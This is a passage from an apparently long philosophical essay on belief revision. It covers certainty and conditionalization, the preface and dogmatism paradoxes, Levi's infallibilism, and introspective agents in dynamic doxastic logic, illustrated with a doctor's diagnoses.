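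A short calculation shows why conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1. If Cr(q) = 1, then q is true in every possibility to which the agent gives any credence, so Cr(q and E) = Cr(E). As long as Cr(E) is above 0, it follows that

Cr(q | E) = Cr(q and E) / Cr(E) = Cr(E) / Cr(E) = 1.

If Cr(E) = 0, the formula requires division by zero and gives no answer. By similar reasoning, a credence of 0 stays at 0.

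Adams can still learn from evidence by conditionalization. She might give credence 0.10 to the allergy, and a test could raise or lower this figure. Brown cannot learn anything this way, because if he already gave the evidence credence 1, none of his credences change. If he gave it credence 0, conditionalization does not tell him what to do.

In practice, certainty is very different from a credence just short of it. Suppose that a scan comes back clear for 10 per cent of patients with an embolism and 90 per cent of patients without one, and that repeated scans are independent. A doctor who starts with credence 0.999 in an embolism will be at about 0.58 after three clear scans and 0.13 after four, while a doctor who starts with credence 1 will still be at 1 after a hundred. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of someone absolutely sure that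 Jupiter has no moons, who may see no need to look through a telescope, or may look and take the bright spots for optical illusions.

*The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) fills the gap in the rule by combining probabilities with degrees of possibility, so that an agent can have a credence in q given E even when its credence in E is 0. The method agrees with conditionalization whenever the evidence has a probability above 0, and extends AGM revision to agents with degrees of belief. With this method, Brown would know how to respond if the scan was clear. He would still have no reason to order the scan, since he would give credence 0 to the result that could teach him something.

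### The preface paradox

A person can believe of each of her beliefs that it is true without believing that they are all true. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs seems rational, but they cannot all be true. Makinson's second example is a philosopher who believes each of her present philosophical views. She would seem rash if she announced that they were all correct, and sensible if she admitted that some of them would turn out to be wrong.

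Makinson's tentative answer was that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole is not. He noted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. His later paper, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012), accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them. It also concludes that joining several uncertain conclusions into one is not reliable.

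A KD45 agent could not write the preface. If it believes each statement, it believes that they are all true, so it cannot consistently believe that one of them is false. In the usual possible-worlds models, it cannot even believe that it has a false belief somewhere, because all its beliefs are true in every possibility it leaves open, as they are for Adams in both of hers. Ding (2021), in *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification*, argues that ideal reasoning and introspection should not commit an agent to such an immodest view of its beliefs as a whole. He describes someone who believes a proposition exactly when she gives it credence 1. A random process picks a number between 0 and 1. For each number in that range, she believes that the process did not pick it, because the chance that it did is 0. But she does not believe that all these beliefs are true, since the process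 must have picked some number.

Ding's example separates the two claims, but it needs more beliefs than even an endless list could contain. If a person gives credence 1 to each of a finite number of statements, the laws of probability require her to give credence 1 to their all being true. An ordinary book makes only finitely many statements, so the example does not help its author.

Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, argues that the many rational but false beliefs people have held, in science and elsewhere, are good evidence that some of their present beliefs are false. He constructs models in which a KD45 agent believes this about itself, and Dekker (2024), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, gives a complete set of axioms for them. In these models the agent believes, for each proposition, that the proposition is true if the agent believes it, but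 also believes that at least one of its beliefs is false. This modesty is coherent, but the agent still follows the rules of KD45, so it cannot believe of any finite list of its beliefs that one of them is false, whereas Makinson's author believes this of the statements in his book.

Williams also defends a person's belief that at least one of their beliefs is false. He denies that it contradicts the person's other beliefs, because nobody believes the conjunction of all their beliefs. Many of those beliefs are unconscious, and the conjunction would be too complex to think. Even if someone did believe it, there would be no contradiction unless they also believed that it included all their beliefs.

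Believing that some of my beliefs are false seems to guarantee that I have a false belief. If all my beliefs were true, this one would be true too, and so some of them would be false after all. Rönnedal (2022), in *The Paradox of Infallibility*, considers someone whose only belief is that some of her beliefs are false. That belief is true if and only if it is false. He is inclined to solve the paradox by restricting the sentences to which a claim about "everything she believes" can apply. Such a restriction would also block the argument that believing I have a false belief guarantees that I do.

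For most practical purposes, a simpler way to be modest is to have credences below 1. Suppose that when Adams is rested, nine in ten of the diagnoses she makes with credence 0.9 are correct. In one week she makes 20 such diagnoses, and her errors are independent. Her credence that all 20 are correct should be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and she should expect about two mistakes. These credences are consistent, and she need not lower her credence in any particular diagnosis.

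She has a reason to ask a colleague to review the cases, because she can expect the review to correct a mistake or two, even though she cannot say which diagnosis she will give up. If she had given each diagnosis credence 1, she would have expected the review to find no mistakes.

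## Certainty that remains open to correction

Credences below 1 leave an agent room to discover a mistake, but people do not hold all their beliefs this way. When Dr Adams compares possible diagnoses, she takes for granted that she has the right patient's chart and divides her credence among the remaining possibilities. If she is certain that the chart is the right one, and certain of everything else she believes outright, it is unclear how she could have a good reason to give up any of these beliefs.

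### The dogmatism paradox

In a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that knowledge seems to entitle people to ignore evidence. Gilbert Harman published a version of the argument the following year. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the original. Applied to an example of Roy Sorensen's, in which Adams has just parked her car at the hospital, it goes like this:

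1. Adams knows that her car is in the car park.
2. If the car is there, any evidence that it is not there is misleading, meaning that it supports a false conclusion.
3. Adams can work this out, so she knows that any evidence against the car's being there is misleading.
4. If she let such evidence influence her, she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, which is what she most wants to avoid.
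5. So she should resolve now to ignore any such evidence.

Step 3 relies on closure, the principle that people know whatever they competently deduce from what they know. Suppose that Doug, a reliable colleague, tells Adams that he saw a tow truck taking away a car just like hers. The argument implies that she should dismiss his report, along with a phone call from the towing company and the sight of an empty parking space.

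Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. After hearing Doug's report, Adams may no longer know that her car is in the car park, and if she does not know that, she does not know that the report is misleading either.

Sorensen explained why her earlier knowledge doesn't help her. Before Doug speaks, she may know that if he reports the car gone, his report is misleading. But she should give up this conditional when she learns that he has reported it gone. Similarly, someone who promises to dance in the street in their underwear if Mary comes to the party is really predicting that Mary will stay away. Sorensen calls such conditionals "junk knowledge", a term Sharon and Spectre discuss in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*.

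For example, suppose Adams has credence 0.99 that the car is there. She thinks Doug would report it gone with probability 0.9 if it were gone, and with probability 0.001 if it were not. The conditional is false only if Doug makes the report and the car is gone, so her credence in it is 1 − 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.99. When he makes the report, her credences in the conditional and in the car's being there both fall to 0.00099/0.00999, or about 0.10. But if she had started with credence 1 that the car was there, both would have stayed at 1.

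Harman's reply leaves several things unexplained. Kripke stressed that his argument was about a resolution Adams makes in advance, while she still has her knowledge. She could switch off her phone so that Doug cannot reach her. Bob Beddor has answered that it is irrational to intend to do something one can foresee will be irrational. Beddor's argument builds on I. J. Good's proof that gathering evidence maximizes expected value when it takes almost no resources, so it is less persuasive when gathering evidence takes substantial resources.

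The problem also arises when evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know this after a short run of heads. She then knows that the run is misleading, but ignoring it seems dogmatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a real case that Rachel Fraser has discussed. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron with tiny drops, they discounted drops that gave results far from the plausible range. This made the measurement more precise, but Fraser thinks the reasoning was viciously circular.

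Sorensen's explanation works only if the person learns of the contrary evidence. In John Hawthorne's example, a football fan, whom Sharon and Spectre call Jim, reads in *The Times* that Manchester United won. Jim deduces that if *The Guardian* reports a different result, it has made a mistake. The paper does misreport the result, but Jim never sees it, so nothing destroys his knowledge of who won. Most people would still deny that he knows what he deduced about *The Guardian*. Sharon and Spectre blame closure, because Jim's evidence supports the result of the match but not any view about errors in the other newspaper.

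Simpson (2024) also rejects step 3 in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*. In Simpson's example, Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She realizes that if a trustworthy friend told her the teacher had cancelled it, she could not reasonably dismiss this as misleading. So she can know about the exam without being in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. Simpson accepts, however, that a person with infallible knowledge could reasonably ignore contrary evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends Kripke's conclusion for anyone who wants above all to avoid losing true beliefs or gaining false ones.

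These replies are therefore of little use to an agent that is certain of all its beliefs. It is more likely to avoid dogmatism by questioning step 4, which concerns what the agent wants.

### Infallible but corrigible

Isaac Levi thought people can legitimately be certain about matters of fact. In *Belief, Doubt, and Evidentialism*, Levi (2008) was absolutely certain that William Seward, the American secretary of state who bought Alaska from Russia, lived most of his life in Auburn, New York, but only fairly confident that the purchase took place in 1867.

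On Levi's view, a proposition is a serious possibility for a person if and only if it is consistent with all her full beliefs. Boyd repeats Levi's example of a tossed coin in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*. It is logically possible that the coin will fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but this is not a serious possibility for anyone who knows how coins behave. A person's full beliefs are true in every possibility she takes seriously, so she is infallible from her own point of view.

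According to Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Levi began as a fallibilist but had decided by 1971 that fallibility and corrigibility are separate matters. Hansson (2010), in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*, describes the difference as one between maximum and permanent certainty. Adams can see no serious possibility that she is wrong about the embolism and still accept that she may change her mind next week.

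A person can also be closed to correction without being certain. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* describes Bill, who has to jump from the thirteenth floor of a burning building. He believes, not very firmly, that he has the nerve to do it. He needs this belief in order to jump, so he refuses to think about the height of the building or his fear of heights.

| | Open to giving up the belief | Resolved to keep the belief |
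|---|---|---|
| No serious possibility of error | Levi's inquirer | Adams, if she follows Kripke's argument |
| Serious possibility of error | A cautious scientist | Bill |

Hansson agrees that fallibility and corrigibility are independent but, as Olsson reports, denies that the infallible parts of a person's knowledge are the ones she is most certain of. This seems right if certainty comes in degrees. Adams may be as sure of the patient's name as she is of anything, and still think that hospitals sometimes mix up their records. Her certainty amounts to infallibility in Levi's sense only if she also treats such a mix-up as not worth considering.

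Levi took much of this picture from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a person needs a positive reason to doubt what she believes. She has to justify any change to her beliefs, but she does not have to justify to herself a belief she has no reason to doubt. So Alston and Foley's question of what entitles an agent to trust its present beliefs does not arise for Levi in the same form.

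One of Levi's examples shows the danger of this view. Before the invasion of Iraq, President Bush and his advisers were presumably certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. On Levi's view, they owed a justification to the public and the United Nations but not to themselves, and they had no reason of their own to let the inspectors continue. They were wrong about the weapons. A person who is certain has no reason of her own to look for evidence, so if she is mistaken, the correction has to start with something she was not looking for.

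### How far ahead to look

Levi believed that certainty leads to dogmatism only in combination with a particular view of what inquiry is for. He called this view messianic realism. The argument from it to dogmatism has five steps:

1. An inquirer should aim at the complete truth about her subject, which she might reach at the end of inquiry.
2. She is certain that all her present beliefs are true.
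3. So she is certain that the complete truth includes all of them.
4. If she gives one up, she may never regain it, and may even come to believe its negation.
5. So she should never give up a belief. The only change she can justify is expansion.

Levi accepted step 2 and found the conclusion absurd, so he rejected step 1 and proposed secular realism instead. On this view, the inquirer wants new information that is free from error, but she considers only the errors that her next change of belief would introduce, as judged by her present beliefs. She does not care whether later changes will lead her to doubt or deny something she now believes, though she may look many steps ahead when she asks how informative her beliefs could become. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and Inquiry* summarizes the view as saying that an inquirer should seek belief, and not permanent belief.

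Suppose Adams is certain that the patient has an embolism. A colleague thinks that the patient has no embolism and that the cause is lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the lining of the lungs. The table shows how Adams would judge three options by her present beliefs.

| Option | Information at the next step | Error at the next step | Error later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the embolism | Same | None | None |
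| Leave both diagnoses open | Less | None | Possible |
| Replace the embolism with lupus | Different | Certain | Certain, unless she changes back |

A messianic realist counts the last column, so she will keep the diagnosis of embolism. A secular realist ignores that column, so she sees an error only in replacing one diagnosis with the other. She can leave both diagnoses open without believing anything false, although she loses information. Levi therefore thought that an inquirer who changes her mind should first suspend judgement and only then accept something new. In AGM theory, the equation that defines revision as contraction followed by expansion is called the Levi identity.

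A secular realist in effect rejects step 4 of Kripke's argument. Adams wants to avoid error now, but she does not mind if evidence later leads her into what she would now call an error, so she has no reason to resolve in advance to ignore that evidence.

Levi accused Peirce of messianic realism. Gava, in *Isaac Levi, Pragmatism and Inquiry*, replies that an inquirer can aim at the truth in the long run and still correct her beliefs. It would be irrational for her to give up a belief while she is certain of it. But new evidence or a contradiction may make her doubt it, and then she no longer thinks that giving it up would mean losing part of the final truth. This explains how she might lose a certainty, but not how she could decide to suspend a belief while still certain of it, which Levi also wanted to allow.

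### Two reasons to give up a certainty

The more common reason is that an observation has made the inquirer's beliefs inconsistent. Levi thought that people often form beliefs by routine, following a programme they adopt before the data come in. For example, Adams may routinely believe whatever the radiologist reports. She is certain that the patient has an embolism and that the scan will therefore show a clot. The radiologist reports that the scan is clear, and by her routine she now believes this too. Her beliefs now contradict each other. Nothing is consistent with all of them, so no possibility is serious for her any longer, and she has to give something up.

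Gava explains that Adams can withdraw the new belief, withdraw the old one that conflicts with it, or suspend judgement between them. Levi's rule is to choose the option with the smallest loss of valuable information, and to suspend judgement if the losses are equal. If Adams uses the diagnosis for only one patient, but treats hundreds using her belief that embolisms show up on scans, she will give up the diagnosis first.

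This rule compares the value of the beliefs, not how likely the radiologist and Adams were to be wrong. Adams could not easily compare those likelihoods anyway, because she can no longer use her inconsistent beliefs to determine which possibilities to consider. Peter Gärdenfors called this condition "epistemic hell". Olsson argued in 2003 that no one could reason their way out of it, because they would have to reason from the inconsistent beliefs. In response, Levi changed his theory so that people leave an inconsistent state by routine rather than deliberation. If Levi is right, Adams must make her important judgements about reliability earlier, when she decides which sources to believe automatically and what to drop if they conflict.

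Levi's other reason is that a rival theory may be informative enough to deserve a hearing, even when an inquirer's beliefs are consistent. He counted explanatory power, simplicity and logical strength as kinds of informational value. Suppose the patient also has a rash and painful joints. Lupus would explain all his symptoms, but an embolism would not explain the rash or joint pain. Adams is still certain that he has an embolism, but she may retreat to what she and her colleague both believe, including that he has either an embolism or lupus. They can then choose tests without assuming that either of them is right.

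Levi held that this kind of common ground is always available, because ruling it out would obstruct inquiry. He used the point against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, whom he understood as claiming that some rival theories cannot be compared from neutral ground. He did not claim that people should always retreat to it, because doing so loses information.

After the retreat, Adams needs a new credence in the embolism. She cannot get one by conditionalizing, because that would leave her credence at 1. Once she has a credence below 1 from some other source, test results can raise or lower it in the usual way.

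### Learning from past mistakes

Fallibilists such as Steinsvold often argue that people's past errors are evidence of present ones. Levi thought this argument undermined itself, because people rely on their present beliefs to judge that past theories were false. If those beliefs may be mistaken, he asked, why should people trust the belief that earlier inquirers made mistakes, and doubt the rest?

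This is a good reply for someone who is certain of everything she believes, because she cannot use some of her certainties to show that another is false unless they contradict each other. But the reply does not show that anyone should be certain of so much. The hospital's record of the sleepless doctor's mistakes relies on later scans and charts, which may well be more trustworthy than a tired doctor's judgement. This gives the doctor a reason to believe the record and doubt today's diagnosis. Levi could reply that a doctor who accepts this was never certain of the diagnosis, but a fallibilist would agree with that.

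Levi's two grounds for contraction also don't cover the nurse's remark, which neither contradicts the diagnosis nor offers another explanation of the symptoms. If the doctor were already certain that the patient had an embolism, neither ground would give her a reason to reconsider.

### Peirce's fallibilism

Peirce thought that science does not stand on a bedrock of fact. He compared it to walking on a bog, where the ground only seems to hold for now. He warned that people block the road of inquiry when they claim absolute certainty about matters of fact, and also when they declare that something can never be known. The philosopher Auguste Comte had said this about the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before scientists began to investigate it with the spectroscope. Levi could accept the second warning but rejected the first, because a certainty that people can later give up does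 not block inquiry.

Peirce also insisted that real doubt needs an external cause, usually a surprise. He mocked philosophers who think they doubt something because they have written on paper that they do. What a person does not doubt at all, he wrote, she must regard as infallible truth. Levi concluded that Peirce held three views that cannot all be true, as Boyd sets them out:

- People may have to revise any of their beliefs.
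- No one can be fully certain of any matter of fact, so every logical possibility is a serious one.
- What a person knows determines which possibilities are serious for her.

If every logical possibility is serious, and knowledge rules out whatever is not serious, then people can know only logic and mathematics. Levi counted these as beyond revision, so no knowledge would be open to correction. He avoided the conflict by giving up the second view.

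Peirce sometimes seems to avoid the conflict between certainty and openness to correction by separating science from practical life. On this view, a person has to believe without reservation in order to act, but a scientist accepts everything provisionally and, strictly speaking, believes none of it. Boyd objects that this would make Peirce a sceptic about science and a dogmatist about everything else. Elizabeth Cooke adds that it would make fallibilism pointless, since no one thought that provisional hypotheses were infallible. She argues that scientists do have beliefs, because they need some to design experiments and interpret results.

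Misak (2022), in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry*, argues that Levi's criticisms do not apply to Peirce's view and that the two agree on the fundamental issues. As Boyd explains her reading, Peirce accepted that people have beliefs they do not doubt, and denied only that they could be absolutely certain of them. On this reading, Peirce and Levi would both let Adams rely on the chart without hesitation and correct herself if it turns out to belong to someone else. They still differ over whether she should say beforehand that the chart might be wrong.

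### The value of giving up a truth

The philosopher Jason Konek argues that Levi's infallibilism is inconsistent with Levi's accounts of rational belief change and epistemic value taken together. He argues that the conflict remains if any other reasonable account of epistemic value replaces Levi's. Adams's decision to consider lupus shows why these views are hard to combine.

A standard measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Adams is certain of the embolism, so she expects an inaccuracy of 0 if she keeps her credence at 1 and 0.4², or 0.16, if she lowers it to 0.6. Tests might later bring her credence back to 1, but she expects that to be no more accurate than keeping it at 1 now. A doctor with credence 0.9, by contrast, expects an inaccuracy of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09, which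 a perfect test would reduce to 0.

Levi would reply that inquirers also want information, and that lupus might explain more. But Adams is certain that the colleague's diagnosis is false. If the tests led her to accept it, she would gain a fuller account of the patient's illness, but one she now considers wrong. If they led her back to the embolism, she would return to the diagnosis she already holds. The hope of a more informative theory therefore gives her a reason to suspend judgement only if she sets aside her certainty that the theory is false.

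Under secular realism, Adams should do this, because accepting lupus would be a later step. The dispute therefore depends mainly on the premise that an inquirer should care about error only at the next step. If that premise holds, suspending judgement introduces no error that counts. Otherwise, an agent who is certain has no reason to choose to reopen a settled question, though it can still lose beliefs when its routines produce a contradiction. The premise is hard to defend. If Adams can plan for how informative her beliefs will be next month, it seems arbitrary to forbid her to care whether they will be true.

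Levi's view is convincing for surprises. People do treat many things as settled, and a clear scan can unexpectedly lead them to doubt those things. His view is less convincing for rival theories. A doctor who orders a lupus test because her colleague's idea deserves a hearing probably already gave that idea at least a small credence.

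## Revision by an agent that knows its own beliefs

Giving up a certainty is a hard case for any theory of belief change, but even forming an opinion where an agent had none can cause problems if the agent knows its own beliefs. Suppose Dr Adams has no opinion on whether her patient is allergic to penicillin, and a test shows that he is. By Vacuity, she adds this to her beliefs and keeps all the others. If she also knows what she believes, this change makes her beliefs contradictory.

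### The paradox

Let a stand for "the patient is allergic to penicillin", and K for everything Adams believes before she reads the test result.

| Step | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adams has no opinion on the allergy. | a ∉ K and ¬a ∉ K | Assumption |
| 2. She believes that she does not believe he is allergic. | ¬Ba ∈ K | Negative introspection |
| 3. She reads the result and keeps this belief. | ¬Ba ∈ K \* a | Vacuity, since ¬a ∉ K |
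| 4. She believes that he is allergic. | a ∈ K \* a | Success |
| 5. She believes that she believes he is allergic. | Ba ∈ K \* a | Positive introspection |
| 6. Her beliefs contradict each other. | Ba and ¬Ba ∈ K \* a | Steps 3 and 5 |

The test was accurate, its result didn't conflict with anything she believed, and she made no mistake in reasoning. Without positive introspection the argument stops at step 4, but she still ends up believing that he is allergic and falsely believing that she doesn't believe it. The argument fails only for an agent with no gaps in its beliefs, such as Dr Brown, because step 1 is never true of such an agent. But an introspective agent without gaps believes it is omniscient, so this is a poor way to avoid the problem.

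The trouble arises because Adams has beliefs about her own beliefs. The test did not change the patient's allergy, but "Adams does not believe he is allergic" was true until she accepted the result and false from then on. Vacuity preserves this sentence because the result does not contradict it, even though accepting the result makes it false. The AGM theory suits agents whose own beliefs are not part of the world they describe. *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (Lindström and Rabinowicz 1997) gives the example of a database that can take in new data but has no beliefs about its own contents.

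### First attempts at a repair

Isaac Levi pointed out a version of the problem in 1988, and Fuhrmann's *Reflective Modalities and Theory Change* (1989) named it the paradox of serious possibility. While Adams has no opinion, she considers it a serious possibility that the patient is not allergic. Under Vacuity, she keeps this judgement after the test, although her new belief rules the possibility out. Fuhrmann proved that the paradox arises even without full introspection, as long as the agent judges correctly, before and after the change, what is possible about a single sentence on which it had no opinion.

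Levi held that such judgements lack truth values, and he put them in a separate, higher-level set instead of the belief set. This preserves Vacuity, but Adams can then have no ordinary beliefs about what she considers possible. Fuhrmann thought this a desperate measure. Suppose a colleague knows that Adams has an open mind about the allergy, and tells her so. It would be odd if he could believe this and she could not.

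Fuhrmann gave up Vacuity instead, along with the Levi identity, which defines revision as contraction followed by expansion. On his definition, Adams revises by a when she removes ¬Ba from her beliefs and remains fully introspective. If she did not believe a, negative introspection would restore ¬Ba, so she can remove it only by believing a. The result is consistent, but she reaches it in a strange way, coming to believe in the allergy by ceasing to believe that she has no such belief. Lindström and Rabinowicz reject negative introspection as a general requirement because, they hold, a person does not form an opinion just by becoming unsure whether she has one. They reject positive introspection on similar grounds, because Adams should be able to stop believing that she believes in the embolism without having to stop believing in the embolism.

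They worked in dynamic doxastic logic (DDL), which the Swedish logician Krister Segerberg developed in the 1990s. It adds an operator for revision to the logic of belief, so that [\*p]Bq means "after revising by p, the agent believes q". Segerberg's basic version covers only beliefs about the external world. When Lindström and Rabinowicz extended it to beliefs about beliefs, the paradox appeared as a theorem:

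(¬B¬a ∧ B¬Ba) → [\*a](Ba ∧ B¬Ba)

If Adams does not rule out the allergy and believes that she does not believe in it, then after learning of it she will believe in it and still believe that she does not. They blamed Preservation, the half of Vacuity on which no belief is lost when the new information is consistent with the old beliefs. They first suggested limiting Preservation to beliefs about the external world. Adams would then keep her belief in the embolism and be free to drop her belief that she does not believe in the allergy (¬Ba). But this weaker rule does not determine which beliefs about herself she should keep, and she should surely go on believing that she believes in the embolism.

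Preservation also fails for certain conditionals. Under the Ramsey test, Adams accepts "if p, then q" exactly when she would believe q on learning p. Suppose the patient is taking penicillin and she believes he has no rash. If she learned that he had one, she would suspect an infection, so she accepts "if he has a rash, he has an infection". Once she knows about the allergy, she would blame the penicillin instead. The allergy contradicts nothing she believed, but she has to give up the conditional because it reflected how she would change her mind. Peter Gärdenfors had already proved that the Ramsey test and Preservation conflict in all but trivial cases, and Lindström and Rabinowicz reproduced his proof in DDL.

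In their more specific proposal, "cautious expansion", Adams removes the belief that she does not believe a (¬Ba) before adding a. This works if her beliefs about her own beliefs are never false. Otherwise she might remove ¬Ba but keep "I believe that I don't believe he is allergic", which would be out of date.

### Accepting a Moore sentence

Suppose Adams has not seen the test result, and a colleague who has tells her, "He is allergic to penicillin, and you don't believe he is." This is true when the colleague says it. In symbols, it is a ∧ ¬Ba, the kind of sentence that Moore found absurd to assert about oneself.

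Success requires Adams to believe the whole sentence after hearing it, but believing the first half makes the second half false. The sensible outcome is that she believes both that he is allergic and that she believes he is. She then rejects the sentence she was told, even though it was true when she heard it, she trusted the speaker, and she learned something from it. Holliday and Icard call a sentence "successful" if it remains true whenever someone learns it, and they describe the Moore sentence as the classic example of an unsuccessful one.

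In *DDL Unlimited*, Lindström and Rabinowicz show that unrestricted Success causes serious problems even without Vacuity, so dropping Vacuity does not help. They also assume that an agent can revise by any sentence, that learning a truth never makes its beliefs inconsistent, and that if its beliefs are consistent, its beliefs about what it does not believe are true. Suppose that Adams does not believe some truth *a*.

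1. Then a ∧ ¬Ba is true, and she can revise by it.
2. By Success, she then believes a ∧ ¬Ba.
3. If her beliefs were consistent, her belief that she does not believe a would be true. But she does believe a, so her beliefs are inconsistent.
4. She has only learned a truth, so her beliefs must be consistent.

The contradiction shows that no truth can be missing from Adams's beliefs, so she is omniscient. A parallel argument, using "I believe a, and a is false" and the assumption that her beliefs about what she does believe are true, shows that she is infallible. She would actually be omniscient and infallible, not just believe that she is. Cautious expansion relies on the same assumptions about introspection and leaves Success unchanged, so it cannot avoid these conclusions.

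### Separating before from after

Lindström and Rabinowicz concluded that they needed to distinguish the state in which an agent holds a belief from the state the belief is about. In the resulting two-dimensional semantics, Adams has two sets of beliefs once she has read the test result:

| Question | Her answer about the time before the test | Her answer about the time after it |
|---|---|---|
| Is he allergic? | Yes | Yes |
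| Do I believe that he is allergic? | No | Yes |

All four answers are correct. The old formula that expressed the paradox is still a theorem, but it now concerns only the middle column, where it is harmless. Describing the last column requires an extra operator that refers to the agent's current state, and with this operator added the formula is no longer valid. The Moore sentence causes no difficulty either. After her colleague's remark, Adams believes that he was allergic and that she did not believe it at the time.

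This repair keeps Success and Vacuity, but only for beliefs about the earlier state. Adams needs further principles to get from the middle column to the last one. This step is easy for facts about the patient, since learning about an allergy does not change the allergy. Many of her beliefs about herself should carry over too, including the belief that she believes there is an embolism. Lindström and Rabinowicz could not find a general rule for which of these beliefs carry over.

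In *Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, Lindström and Rabinowicz contrast this backward-looking kind of revision, which they think is typical of perception, with a forward-looking kind. In forward-looking revision, the agent must reach a state in which it believes p about that same state, as when someone instructs a computer to reorganize its "beliefs" to include p. This kind of revision can obey Success but not Preservation, and for some sentences the task is impossible. For example, Adams could make herself believe "he is allergic, and I don't believe it" about her new state only by becoming inconsistent.

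Giacomo Bonanno's *Temporal Interaction of Information and Belief* (2007) uses a separate belief operator for each date. If B₀ represents Adams's beliefs before the test and B₁ represents her beliefs after it, she ends up with B₁a and B₁¬B₀a. She now believes that he is allergic and that she did not believe this before the test. The contradiction would require B₁¬B₁a, which does not follow. The drawback is that "I believe" no longer has the same meaning for Adams at every date.

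In Johan van Benthem's approach, revision changes the whole model. At first Adams leaves open some possibilities in which the patient is allergic and some in which he is not, so it is true in all of them that she does not believe he is allergic. When she learns of the allergy, the possibilities in which he is allergic become more plausible to her than the others, which she no longer leaves open. Her beliefs in each possibility then have to be worked out again, and "Adams does not believe he is allergic" becomes false. Vacuity therefore fails for sentences about her beliefs, though it still holds for simple facts about the patient.

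Enqvist and Olsson (2013), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, argue that these three repairs are essentially the same. They translate van Benthem's logic into the two-dimensional one, and the two-dimensional one into Bonanno's, preserving valid inferences. They compare this to the discovery that several definitions of a computable function are equivalent. The comparison is slightly too strong, because each of those definitions can be translated into the others, while Enqvist and Olsson prove translations in only one direction. Still, researchers reached this repair from very different starting points, which is some evidence for it.

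### Changing revision or giving up Success

Segerberg's own solution was to redefine revision, in *Moore problems in full dynamic doxastic logic*. To revise by a, Adams should apply the old operation to a ∧ Ba, "he is allergic and I believe that he is". This conjunction conflicts with her earlier belief that she does not believe he is allergic, so Vacuity no longer applies and she must give up that belief. Similar problems can arise with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, but Segerberg showed that standard logics of belief with positive introspection rule them out.

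Enqvist and Olsson object that Segerberg gives no reason for the new definition except that it avoids the paradox. They ask why an agent that learns that it is raining must also learn that it believes it is raining. An agent may form beliefs by routine without reflecting on them, as Adams does if she automatically accepts whatever the laboratory reports. Segerberg's definition doesn't fit such an agent, whereas a distinction between before and after works whether or not the agent reflects. Another problem with his solution is that, in the logics he recommends, revising by a Moore sentence always leads to inconsistent beliefs, so one true remark from Adams's colleague could make her beliefs inconsistent.

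Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014), in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, reject Success for sentences about the agent's own beliefs. They distinguish two kinds of revision:

- Static revision yields Adams's new view of how things were before she learned something. Success always holds here.
- Dynamic revision yields her view of how things are afterwards. Success holds for sentences about the patient, but it fails for the Moore sentence.

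They also found that an axiom system Segerberg had earlier proposed for full DDL was unsound, because the Moore sentence is a counterexample to its unrestricted Success axiom. They accept the idea behind the two-dimensional semantics, but object that Lindström and Rabinowicz preserve Success only in appearance, by giving the operator for "after revision" a meaning that refers to the time before the revision. The disagreement is mostly about notation, since both sides think that Adams should believe her colleague's remark as a claim about the past but not as a claim about the present. Baltag and colleagues' version has the advantage of showing plainly that even an agent that fully trusts its source must check whether accepting a sentence would make that sentence false.

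### Updating a self-assessment

A judgement about whether one is right is also a belief about one's beliefs. Before the test, Adams can say "I have no false belief about the allergy", and she is correct because she has no belief about it at all. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples and the patient is not allergic. When she accepts the result, her judgement becomes false, although nothing about the patient has changed. Bonanno's dates distinguish her beliefs before and after the test. "If I believed before the test that he was allergic, he is allergic" is true because she did not believe it then. "If I believe after the test that he is allergic, he is allergic" depends on whether the laboratory's result is correct. An introspective Adams will accept both statements, but she accepts the second because it follows from her new belief, and she cannot infer it from the first.

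Unfavourable judgements also go out of date. Before the test, Adams believes that she is missing a truth about the allergy. The result does not contradict this, so under Vacuity she would keep this belief and conclude that he is allergic and that she does not believe it. The same can happen with a count of errors. Suppose an audit shows that exactly two of the 20 diagnoses in her records are wrong, and she finds and corrects one of them. Finding the error does not refute the statement "two of the diagnoses in my records are wrong", but after the correction only one is wrong.

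Conditionalization has the same limitation. Suppose Adams has credence 0.10 in the allergy and is certain that this is her credence. The test is positive for 90 per cent of patients with the allergy and 1 per cent of those without it. After a positive result, her credence in the allergy should be 0.09/0.099, or about 0.91. But conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1, so she would remain certain that her credence in the allergy is 0.10, which was true only before the test.

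Adams therefore has to reassess her own reliability after each change of belief. Often her assessment will stay the same. For example, learning about the allergy gives her no reason to change her mind about the embolism, so she can still judge that she is right about it. But she is entitled to keep that judgement only if she still has her belief in the embolism and her grounds for it.

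## What a reasoner can prove about its own soundness

If an agent could establish that it will never believe anything false, it would no longer have to reassess its reliability after every change of belief. An introspective agent already takes its present beliefs to be true. This is harmless while those beliefs are about patients and scans, but it can lead to error and even contradiction once the agent can form sentences about what it will believe.

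### The conceited reasoner

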